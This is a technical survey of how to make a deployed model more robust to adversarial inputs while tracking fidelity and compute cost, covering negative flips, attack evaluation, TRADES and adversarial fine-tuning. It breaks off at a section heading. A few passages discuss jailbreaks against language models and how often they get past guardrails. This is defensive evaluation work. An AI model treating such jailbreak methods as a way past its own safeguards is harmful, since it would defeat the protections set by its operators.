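# Fidelity, Computational Cost and Adversarial Robustness When Modifying a Deployed Model

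## What is being traded: fidelity, computation and robustness

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep working when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. A printed sticker on an object can make an image classifier mislabel it, and a carefully worded prompt can get a chatbot to give instructions it would normally refuse to give. An operator whose deployed model already has users and other software depending on it may want to make it more robust without replacing it. The operator can continue training the weights, attach a small extra component, run the model several times on each input, combine it with other models, or filter its inputs and outputs.

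Each of these options starts from a base model, meaning the deployed model before modification, and each has drawbacks. The modified model may fail on ordinary inputs that the base model handled, and it may be slower or larger. The added robustness may also be smaller than its developers measured. Comparing the options therefore requires measuring fidelity, overhead and robustness.

### Fidelity

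Fidelity is how well the modified model preserves the base model's performance on ordinary inputs. The usual measure is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. For a language model, operators also track the refusal rate on harmless requests. Both measures are averages, so they can stay the same even when many individual answers change.

Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can agree on every input, if they make identical errors, or disagree on 20% of inputs, if their errors never coincide. In the second case, an operator who replaces one with the other sees no change in accuracy, even though the new model gets a tenth of all inputs wrong that the old model got right.

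Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, named such cases negative flips: inputs that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. Their negative flip rate is the share of negative flips among all $N$ test inputs:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left(\hat y_i^{\,\text{old}} = y_i \ \text{and}\ \hat y_i^{\,\text{new}} \neq y_i\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the true label, $\hat y_i$ is a model's prediction, and $\mathbf{1}$ is one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. The change in accuracy is the rate of positive flips (wrong before, right now) minus the rate of negative flips. If accuracy falls, the negative flip rate is therefore at least as large as the fall, but we can't tell from the fall alone how much larger it is.

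Real models fall between the two extremes. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, a deep image classifier, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images, which implies about 5.2% negative flips if the flips split evenly. If the two copies had erred independently, the expected rate would have been 0.783 × 0.217, or 17%, so they mostly get the same images wrong.

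Agreement can be finer than a matching label. A classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(f_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(f_j)}$$

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Two models can output the same label with very different logits, and it is usually easier to change the label of the one whose top two logits are closer together. To protect fidelity during training, Yan and colleagues penalized drift from the old model's logits, with extra weight on images that the old model had classified correctly. In a retraining test on a smaller network, the negative flip rate fell from 6.44% to 2.35% while the error rate barely changed, from 30.29% to 30.47%, so an operator can improve agreement with the old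 model without improving accuracy.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) found negative flips in language models too. It examined five updates within families of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 20 percentage points, but also produced negative flips. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the old models had solved between 121 and 296 of the problems analysed, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of these. Sheng and Lu divide the number of flips by the old model's correct answers, whereas Yan and colleagues divide by all inputs, so Sheng and Lu's rates are higher for the same behaviour. The ResNet pair's 5.2% would be 6.6% by Sheng and Lu's measure.

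An operator can use the old model's low confidence to flag inputs likely to flip, which works fairly well on multiple-choice questions but less well on HumanEval, another programming test. Ranking answers by low confidence put a flipped answer above a kept one 74% to 84% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, and 44% to 64% of the time on HumanEval. Chance is 50% on both. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) also notes that flips can affect high-confidence inputs, for instance where a model had relied on a spurious correlation.

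The measure also applies when a component is added to a model rather than the model being replaced. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses it for a model that can now decline to answer but otherwise keeps its answers. On ordinary inputs, such an addition can do harm only by withholding an answer that would have been correct. The same is true of a filter that either blocks a prompt or lets it through, so its negative flips are the good answers that users don't receive because the prompt was blocked.

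### Overhead

Overhead is the computation, delay or memory that a modification adds. It can be one-off, incurred during training, or per-query, incurred on every use. The difference is large at scale. For example, a thousand GPU-hours of retraining spread over a billion queries works out to 3.6 milliseconds of GPU time per query, and the retrained model runs as fast as before. A defence that runs the model ten times on each input makes serving roughly ten times as expensive for as long as it is used.

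Per-query computation, delay and memory can increase by different amounts. Running two models side by side on separate processors doubles the computation and memory but may add almost no delay, while running them one after the other on a single processor adds delay as well. Throughput, the number of inputs processed per second, also depends on the hardware and on how many inputs the operator batches together, so figures from different papers are seldom directly comparable. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, timed nine defences that carry out extra iterative computation for each input and found slowdowns from 2-fold to 518-fold.

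### Robustness and threat models

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, within stated limits, to make the model err. The threat model sets those limits and specifies what the attacker knows, so a robustness figure cannot be interpreted without a threat model.

The main distinction in what attackers know is between white-box and black-box attackers. A white-box attacker has the weights and the full details of the defence, and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the logits. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, and in the hardest case sees only the final label. Black-box attackers can still attempt a transfer attack, in which they build adversarial examples on a substitute model and try them on the real one.

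Most work on images permits the attacker only norm-bounded changes, which add a perturbation $\delta$ to the image $x$ subject to $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a common setting for the small images of the CIFAR-10 benchmark, each pixel value can change by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The $\ell_2$ norm limits the Euclidean size of the change, and the $\ell_0$ norm limits how many values change.

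An adversarial patch reverses the restriction. The attacker may paint anything whatever, but only inside one region of the image, which can lie anywhere. (A model patch, a small change or addition to a deployed model, is a defence and has nothing to do with it except the word.)

Jailbreaks are prompts that get a language model past its safety training. In *SoK*, a survey of defences against them, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define the attacker's aim as finding, among all possible token sequences, the prompt most likely to produce a response that a judge classifies as harmful. The prompt does not have to stay within a distance $\varepsilon$ of an original, so robustness is much harder to prove. The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score each response from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a successful attack; a lower cut-off would have made every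 defence look worse.

Threat models also enter training. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns, solves a min-max problem:

$$\min_{f}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x_i' \in \mathcal{B}(x_i)} L\big(y_i, f(x_i')\big)$$

$\mathcal{B}(x_i)$ is the set of altered inputs that the threat model allows, and the loss $L$ grows as the model assigns less probability to the true class. The inner maximisation represents the attacker's search for the worst permitted version of each training input, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those versions. Training this way takes a lot of computation because every step has to run an attack first, but it only has to be done once.

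### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

Robust accuracy is accuracy under a given attack. Operators want to know a model's accuracy under the strongest attack that the threat model allows, but for a large network this is usually infeasible to compute exactly. An attack searches for adversarial examples and can miss ones that exist. The evaluator counts an image as safe whenever the attack finds none, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

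Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a procedure proves that the model answers correctly under every attack in the threat model. It is a lower bound on accuracy under those attacks, because the model may also withstand them on inputs where the proof fails. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains that a certified robust accuracy of 61.6% against a square patch covering 2% of the image means no attacker using a patch of that size and shape can push accuracy on the test set below 61.6%, however well the attacker knows the defence. The guarantee does not cover a larger patch or a faint perturbation of the whole image.

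If a defence has, for example, 45% certified and 60% measured robust accuracy, its true robust accuracy is between the two. Better attacks narrow this range by lowering the upper bound, and better proofs narrow it by raising the lower bound. Most defences have no certified accuracy, so only the upper bound is known.

Robust accuracy is also an average, so it can improve even when an update introduces new vulnerabilities. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, found that image classifiers with higher robust accuracy than their predecessors were still fooled by attacks on some inputs where the older models had withstood them. They call these errors robustness negative flips and count them by attacking each model separately, since an adversarial example built for one may not fool the other.

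### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Measured robustness depends on the attack used, so researchers have tried to standardise the attacks. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks in sequence and counts an input as robust only if all of them fail. It needs no tuning, which makes results comparable and weak evaluations less common. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, relies on it.

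*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes limits of evaluation with AutoAttack. Standard practice is to report results at a single perturbation size, although one model can lead at a small $\varepsilon$ and trail at a larger one. When they varied $\varepsilon$ for the $\ell_2$ norm on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. AutoAttack also doesn't show how far its result is from the worst case, so a high score can mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack was poorly suited to it.

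That second problem is especially serious for modified models. RobustBench excludes models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or optimise something during inference, because a standard attack can fail on them for reasons unrelated to robustness. Many add-on defences have at least one of these properties. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which an evaluator designs with knowledge of the particular defence.

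A case from Croce and colleagues shows how much a measured robustness gain can depend on the details of the attack. Kang and colleagues had added a layer to a robust CIFAR-10 classifier that computes its output by solving a differential equation. They reported robust accuracy of 57.76%, against 53.69% for the original classifier, using AutoAttack both directly and as a transfer attack from that classifier. But AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the model it is run on. Because the original classifier was hard to fool, most of the images transferred to the defended model were clean. Croce and colleagues instead transferred images from an attack that tried to maximize the loss on every image. On 1,000 test images, the defended model scored 52.2% and the original classifier 53.9%, so the extra layer had doubled inference time without improving robustness.

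The published robustness figures were too high for all nine defences in the study, and four of the defences made the underlying model less robust than it was without them. A reported gain in robustness is best treated as provisional if the defence has been tested only against a standard attack.

### Two published scorecards

Few papers report fidelity, computation and robustness together. Two exceptions come from very different parts of the field. Xiang and colleagues built a family of certified defences against adversarial patches that can be adjusted to favour speed or robustness. Wang and colleagues proposed the Security-Efficiency-Utility framework for guardrails, which are components that screen a language model's prompts, internal states or responses and block what looks harmful.

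| | Xiang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Certified robust accuracy | Attack success rate; pass guardrail rate |
| Fidelity | Clean accuracy | False positive rate on harmless prompts |
| Overhead | Images per second | Extra delay; extra peak GPU memory |
| Bound on robustness | Lower | Upper |

The framework uses two security rates. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get past the guardrail and draw a harmful response from the model behind it. The pass guardrail rate is the share that get past the guardrail, whether or not the model then refuses. In the tests, a filter that looks for unnaturally garbled text let through 96% of jailbreaks. The attack success rate was only 24%, the same as without the filter, because the language model itself refused most of the jailbreaks.

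Extra delay is the average response time with the guardrail minus the time without it. It can be negative because blocking a prompt early avoids generating an answer. Extra memory is the same difference in peak GPU memory use. The false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless prompts the tester picks. The highest rate for any guardrail was 8.3% on everyday instructions and 22.1% on harmless prompts chosen to look toxic.

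The robustness rows are the hardest to compare. Xiang and colleagues' number covers every attacker within a narrow threat model, while Wang and colleagues' covers nine attacks within a very broad one. Only three of those nine adjust their prompts to the defended system during the attack. Neither scorecard includes negative flips or the one-time computation used for training.

### The Pareto frontier

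Combining fidelity, computation and robustness into one score fixes their relative weights, which may not match an operator's priorities. Wang and colleagues rank guardrails by rescaling five metrics to run from 0 to 1 and averaging them, so delay and memory together carry two fifths of the weight and false positives one fifth. The guardrail with the lowest attack success rate came last because it was also slow and large.

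The Pareto frontier lets us compare designs without choosing weights for the measures. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The frontier is the set of designs that no other design dominates, so switching from one of them to improve one measure means doing worse on another. The figures below are invented.

| Design | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Model runs per query |
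|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 5% | 1 |
| A | 84% | 55% | 1 |
| B | 88% | 54% | 3 |
| C | 86% | 50% | 4 |
| D | 83% | 60% | 20 |

B dominates C because it is more accurate, is more robust and uses less computation. The other four are on the frontier, and which to use depends on the operator's needs. An operator limited to one run per query must choose between the base model and A.

The frontier depends on which measures the table includes and how accurate their values are. Suppose that 4% of inputs are negative flips under C and 6% under B, which is compatible with the accuracies shown. Adding that column puts C back on the frontier, and an operator whose users hate regressions might well prefer it. Or suppose that an adaptive attack designed against D lowers its robust accuracy from 60% to 52%. A then beats D on all three measures, at a twentieth of the running cost.

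## Why accuracy, robustness and computation conflict

Real classifiers form the same kind of frontier as the invented designs, and the more robust ones are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 against $\ell_\infty$ attackers of increasing strength. Ordinary training gave 92.20% clean accuracy, and adversarial training gave the following:

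| $\varepsilon$ in training and attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Using clean images for half of each training batch did not remove the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell to 37.56%.

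Accuracy and robustness may conflict for two reasons. The task may not allow any classifier to be both accurate and robust, so every defence has to sacrifice some of one or the other. Or such a classifier may exist but current training doesn't find it, in which case better methods, more data or larger models could help.

### A task where the conflict is provable

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task of the unavoidable kind. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

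$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

Each weak feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred a distance $\eta$ from zero on the label's side. With $d = 10{,}000$ weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 leaves the centre at 0.03 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.01. The centre is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time. The strong feature, with $p = 0.95$, matches the label only 95% of the time.

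An attacker who can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$ can subtract $0.06y$ from each weak feature. This moves the centre from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the average then gives the wrong label 99.87% of the time. The attacker can't flip the sign of the strong feature, because that would take a change of more than 1.

The attack makes inputs from one class look like unusual inputs from the other. Suppose the label and the strong feature are both $+1$. After the attack, the weak features have the distribution that belongs to label $-1$. A clean input with label $-1$ has exactly the same distribution when its strong feature is wrong, that is, $+1$. No classifier can tell these two cases apart, so one that labels the clean input correctly more often also mislabels the attacked input more often.

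Let $a$ be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature agrees with the label, and $b$ its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature disagrees. Then

$$\text{clean error} = pa + (1-p)b, \qquad \text{robust accuracy} \le (1-p)a + pb$$

Multiplying the clean error by $p/(1-p)$ gives $\frac{p^2}{1-p}a + pb$. This is at least as large as the limit on robust accuracy, because $p \ge 1/2$. A classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ therefore satisfies

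$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both, which is the limit at $\delta = 0.05$. Above 95%, each additional point of clean accuracy lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points.

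More data can't remove this tradeoff, because the bound applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. The training objective still matters. For a slightly larger $\eta$, Tsipras and colleagues proved that a standard linear classifier trained in the ordinary way gets more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training sets the weights on the weak features to zero, which makes clean and robust accuracy both equal to $p$.

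The proof depends on a strong feature that is sometimes wrong and an attacker who can reverse all the weak ones. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in a linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training put weight on pixels only faintly correlated with the digit, and adversarial training kept only the strongly correlated ones. This result makes the mechanism plausible for real images, but it doesn't show that classes of real images overlap as the artificial ones do.

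### TRADES: setting the exchange rate

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided the errors under attack into two groups. Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. An attacker can push these across. Robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, is the sum:

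$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

This holds for every classifier and doesn't imply a conflict, since both terms could be zero. The terms conflict when moving the decision boundary away from some inputs means misclassifying others. In Zhang and colleagues' example, inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the label alternates in stripes of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can move any input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and a robust error of 50%.

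Gradient-based training can't minimise a count of errors directly, so Zhang and colleagues derived a smooth upper bound and built a training method from it, called TRADES. For several classes, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,L\big(f(X),Y\big) + \beta \max_{X' \in \mathcal{B}(X)} L\big(f(X), f(X')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean inputs. The second penalises the largest change in prediction that an attacker can cause. At each training step, the algorithm adds slight random noise to an image, because the gradient of the second term is zero at the image itself. It then takes about ten gradient steps to find the $X'$ whose prediction differs most from the clean one, and updates the model's weights using both terms. TRADES compares the attacked prediction with the clean prediction, rather than with the true label as in ordinary adversarial training, so the second term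 can use unlabelled images.

The weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, sets how much clean accuracy training gives up for robustness. They varied it for a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 0.031$ (about 8/255):

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

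Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robustness by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robustness by only 6.0. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the same range of weights lowers clean accuracy by a quarter of a point, so the loss depends heavily on the task.

These robust accuracies are upper bounds from a 20-step gradient attack. A larger network trained with $\beta = 6$ scored 56.61% against that attack, and RobustBench lists it at 53.08% under AutoAttack. An operator can fine-tune a deployed model with the TRADES loss instead of training a new one.

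### Classes in real datasets are far apart

The stripes in Zhang and colleagues' example touch, and the bell curves in the Tsipras task overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether real images are that close together by measuring the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label in four datasets. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the smallest distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.212, almost seven times the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.031. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it was 0.094 after they removed three duplicate or very noisy examples out of 73,257. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was at least as large in each dataset.

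If inputs from different classes always lie at least $2r$ apart, there is a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy against attacks that move an input by less than $r$. This classifier chooses the class whose nearest member is closest to the input. A clean input is at distance zero from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. After an attacker moves it by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so the classifier still chooses the correct class.

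The Tsipras bound does not apply to separated data. It holds only for an attack as large as the distance between the centres of the two classes' weak features, while standard attacks on these datasets are several times smaller than the distance between classes. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and not from the data.

Their proof leaves a large practical gap, however, because the classifier requires every possible image of each class and a dataset contains only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that well-separated samples do not guarantee perfect accuracy on all images. Separation in $\ell_\infty$ is also easy to satisfy, because one very different pixel is enough to put two images far apart. Two photographs of cats may be as far from each other as a cat is from a dog, so the distances are a poor measure of how hard the boundary is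 to learn. Tsipras and colleagues had also allowed that classifiers could be both accurate and robust, but they argued that models might still rely on fragile features for their high accuracy and lose some of it when training rules those features out.

Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the problem lies at least partly in how well adversarially trained networks generalize to new images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network became both accurate and robust on its training images, classifying 99.8% correctly without an attack and about 93% under attack, but on test images the figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. With ordinary training, accuracy without an attack fell far less, from 100% to 93.8%.

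Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting, recovered some of the loss. With TRADES on SVHN at $\beta = 3$, it raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10 at $\beta = 6$, robust accuracy rose from 48.58% to 52.32%, but clean accuracy barely changed and stayed about nine points below that of ordinary training. All these robust accuracies were measured against a ten-step attack.

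### Limited data can create the conflict

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that robust training can reduce accuracy even when a perfect model exists and every training label is correct. The paper used linear regression, where the model predicts a weighted sum of the input features. When several sets of weights fit the data exactly, the method picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length.

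A small example shows how this goes wrong. Let the true weights be $(1, 0, 1)$. Training on the single input $(0,0,1)$, whose correct output is 1, gives the weights $(0,0,1)$. Now add the input $(1,1,0)$, whose correct output is also 1. Many sets of weights fit both points, and the shortest is $(0.5,\,0.5,\,1)$. The extra point halves the error in the first weight but creates an error in the second, which was correct before.

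Suppose the features vary independently around zero, and the second has nine times the variance of the first. The expected squared error then rises from 1 to $0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 9 = 2.5$. Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled points and can similarly increase the error. This increase disappears once there are enough varied data to determine all the weights.

Raghunathan and colleagues found evidence for this explanation in neural networks. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. On MNIST, however, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were few and reduced it when they were plentiful. The effect of more data therefore varies between datasets, and neither trend shows what would happen with unlimited data.

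One remedy is robust self-training, which uses unlabelled images to keep the robust model's predictions close to those of an ordinary model. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that it removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise. On CIFAR-10, with extra unlabelled images, it had lower clean and robust error than plain adversarial training at every training-set size they tried. Yang and colleagues tested a version without extra images and got clean accuracy between 83.9% and 85.1%, well below the 93.8% from ordinary training, so the extra images seem to matter a great deal.

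Recent work suggests that adversarial training loses some accuracy without gaining robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, identified CIFAR-10 training images for which an attack a tenth of the usual size could change the model's prediction. Weakening the training attack on those images hardly changed the final robustness, and choosing a suitable strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other images reduced robustness.

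Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, found that successful attacks on an adversarially trained network changed its logits less than failed ones did. They infer that adversarial training already suppresses these changes too strongly, and that the problem is a decision boundary too close to the images on which attacks succeed. Earlier methods had assumed that the network needed to learn these images more thoroughly. Researchers therefore still disagree about what causes the trade-off in practice, although they have several ways to reduce it.

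### Smooth models need more parameters

A classifier resists small perturbations if its outputs change slowly as the input changes. The Lipschitz constant $L$ bounds this rate, so moving the input a distance $t$ changes the output by at most $Lt$. Yang and colleagues estimated the steepest change near each CIFAR-10 test image. The average was 426 for an ordinary network, 26 after adversarial training and 13 after TRADES with $\beta = 6$.

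Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model which fits its training data smoothly has to be large. For $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each and a model with $P$ parameters, they showed that, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\text{Lipschitz constant} \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}}$$

Fitting the labels alone takes roughly $n$ parameters, which makes the right-hand side about $\sqrt{d}$. Reducing it to a constant takes about $nd$ parameters, or $d$ times as many. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so fitting the labels would take about 50,000 parameters and fitting them smoothly would take about 150 million. These are rough orders of magnitude. Images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, which probably lowers the second figure considerably.

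The theorem assumes that the labels are somewhat noisy, that the model fits them more closely than the noise justifies, and that the model's parameter values are not extremely large. It also assumes isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional Gaussian distributions and some others, under which any slowly changing function is almost constant across most inputs. Under these conditions a small model can't fit the data smoothly, but a large one is not guaranteed to do so. The theorem also doesn't directly limit robust accuracy on test images, since a classifier can be steep where there are no images.

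Even when a robust model exists, it can also be hard to find. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) constructed a task in which learning an accurate classifier is easy, but learning one that is also robust takes far more computation. The task is artificial, like the Tsipras task, and doesn't show that the same difficulty arises with photographs.

A larger network adds computation to every query, while a harder search for adversarial examples adds it only once, during training. Taking ten attack steps before every weight update requires roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. This fits Zhang and colleagues' remark in 2019 that adversarial training was typically more than ten times slower. They also pointed to newer algorithms that remove most of the extra computation.

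### How far scaling can go

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measured how robustness grows with computation. The researchers trained CIFAR-10 classifiers of different sizes on different numbers of synthetic images produced by a generative model. They then fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict robustness from model size, dataset size and the quality of the synthetic images.

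The formulas showed that earlier leading models had a poor balance of model size and training data for the computation they used. Bartoldson and colleagues improved this balance and beat the previous best result with 20% less computation in training and 70% less per query. Part of the computation that robustness had seemed to require was therefore wasted. Their largest model used much more computation and reached about 74% robust accuracy.

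The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much computation goes into training. This prediction extrapolates well beyond the models that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, and it assumes that training methods stay broadly the same. To see where the limit might come from, they showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best model. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer clearly showed the original object.

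That result complicates an argument by Raghunathan and colleagues, who reasoned that an accurate and robust classifier must exist because people classify images accurately and are unaffected by imperceptible changes. On CIFAR-10's tiny images, a change of 8/255 per pixel sometimes alters what a person sees. In those cases the original label is no longer correct, and a model that gives a different one has arguably not made a mistake.

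### RobustBench in 2026

In early April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench was still one that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024. The table shows how the results developed. All the networks are WideResNets, a common family of image classifiers, and the two numbers in each name give the network's depth and width.

| Network and year | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
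|---|---|---|---|
| 28-10, undefended | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 34-10, adversarial training, 2018 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 34-10, TRADES, 2019 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 28-10, 2021 | 1 million | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| 28-10, 2023 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 70-16, 2023 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

MeanSparse, a small component added to the 2024 model, scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but only 73.10% under the strongest known attack.

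Since 2019, clean and robust accuracy have risen together. The fairest comparison is among the three 28-10 networks, which share an architecture. On clean images, the 2021 version is 7.5 points less accurate than the undefended one, and the 2023 version is only 2.3 points less accurate. Robust accuracy rose by 6.6 points from 2021 to 2023. The 2023 version was trained on more and better synthetic images, so quantity alone may not explain the gain, but the result still fits the view that much of the lost accuracy comes from limited data.

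The 2024 model is only 1.1 points less accurate than the undefended network, but it is much larger. The best current methods for ordinary training get close to 100% on CIFAR-10, so robustness lowers accuracy by closer to five or six points. Negative flips, which RobustBench doesn't count, could add to that loss.

The trade-off is worse on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The best model on RobustBench there has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. A smaller 28-10 network from the same 2023 paper, trained with the same number of synthetic images, has 72.58% and 38.77%. The larger network is better on both measures but needs more computation for every query.

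### Which conflicts are unavoidable

Accuracy and robustness inevitably conflict when an attacker can make inputs from one class indistinguishable from inputs of another. The Tsipras task is designed to meet this condition, and Bartoldson and colleagues' human study suggests that a minority of attacked CIFAR-10 images also meet it. For the other images, no proof rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust, and progress on RobustBench suggests that current models are still some way from the limit.

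Bubeck and Sellke prove the conflict between smoothness and model size under their assumptions. The computation needed for a given level of robustness is known from experiments, and it has already fallen as methods improved. The predicted ceiling of 90% is also based on experiments, and applies to one dataset and one attack size.

An operator with a fixed dataset, a fixed model size and a limited training budget will usually face all these conflicts at once. Extra data and computation can weaken the conflict between accuracy and robustness, but most of the gains in the table came from training new networks on millions of additional images. Someone modifying a deployed model may not have the resources to do that.

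## Changing the weights of a deployed model

An operator who lacks the resources to train a new robust network can continue training the deployed one. The architecture and the computation per query stay the same. However, the extra training requires a one-off amount of computation, and every weight update can reduce fidelity by changing the model's answers on ordinary inputs.

### Adversarial fine-tuning

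Adversarial fine-tuning is adversarial training that starts from the deployed weights. The attack in each update is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}(x)}\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(y, f(x_t))\big)\Big)$$

The sign of the gradient gives the direction to move each pixel value, and $\alpha$ is the size of the move. The projection $\Pi$ keeps each pixel value within $\varepsilon$ of its original value.

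Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. An update with $k$ attack steps therefore takes about $k+1$ times as much computation as an ordinary one. Fine-tuning takes less computation in total than training from scratch because it makes fewer updates. For example, Angioni and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifiers for 12 epochs (passes through the training data), while adversarial training from scratch often takes 100.

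The operator can also reduce $k$ to one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$, so an update costs about twice as much as an ordinary one. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty fast methods and trained the same small network, ResNet-18, with each of them for 100 epochs. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at $\varepsilon = 8/255$:

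| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |
| LIET, single-step | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 s |
| FGSM-RS-CS, single-step | 80.54% | 48.64% | 1,824 s |
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 s |

LIET, which removes label information from the training attack, comes within half a point of multi-step training and takes 37% as long. Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET, so an independent comparison would be useful. FGSM-RS-CS combines a random starting point with a penalty that keeps training smooth.

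### Catastrophic overfitting

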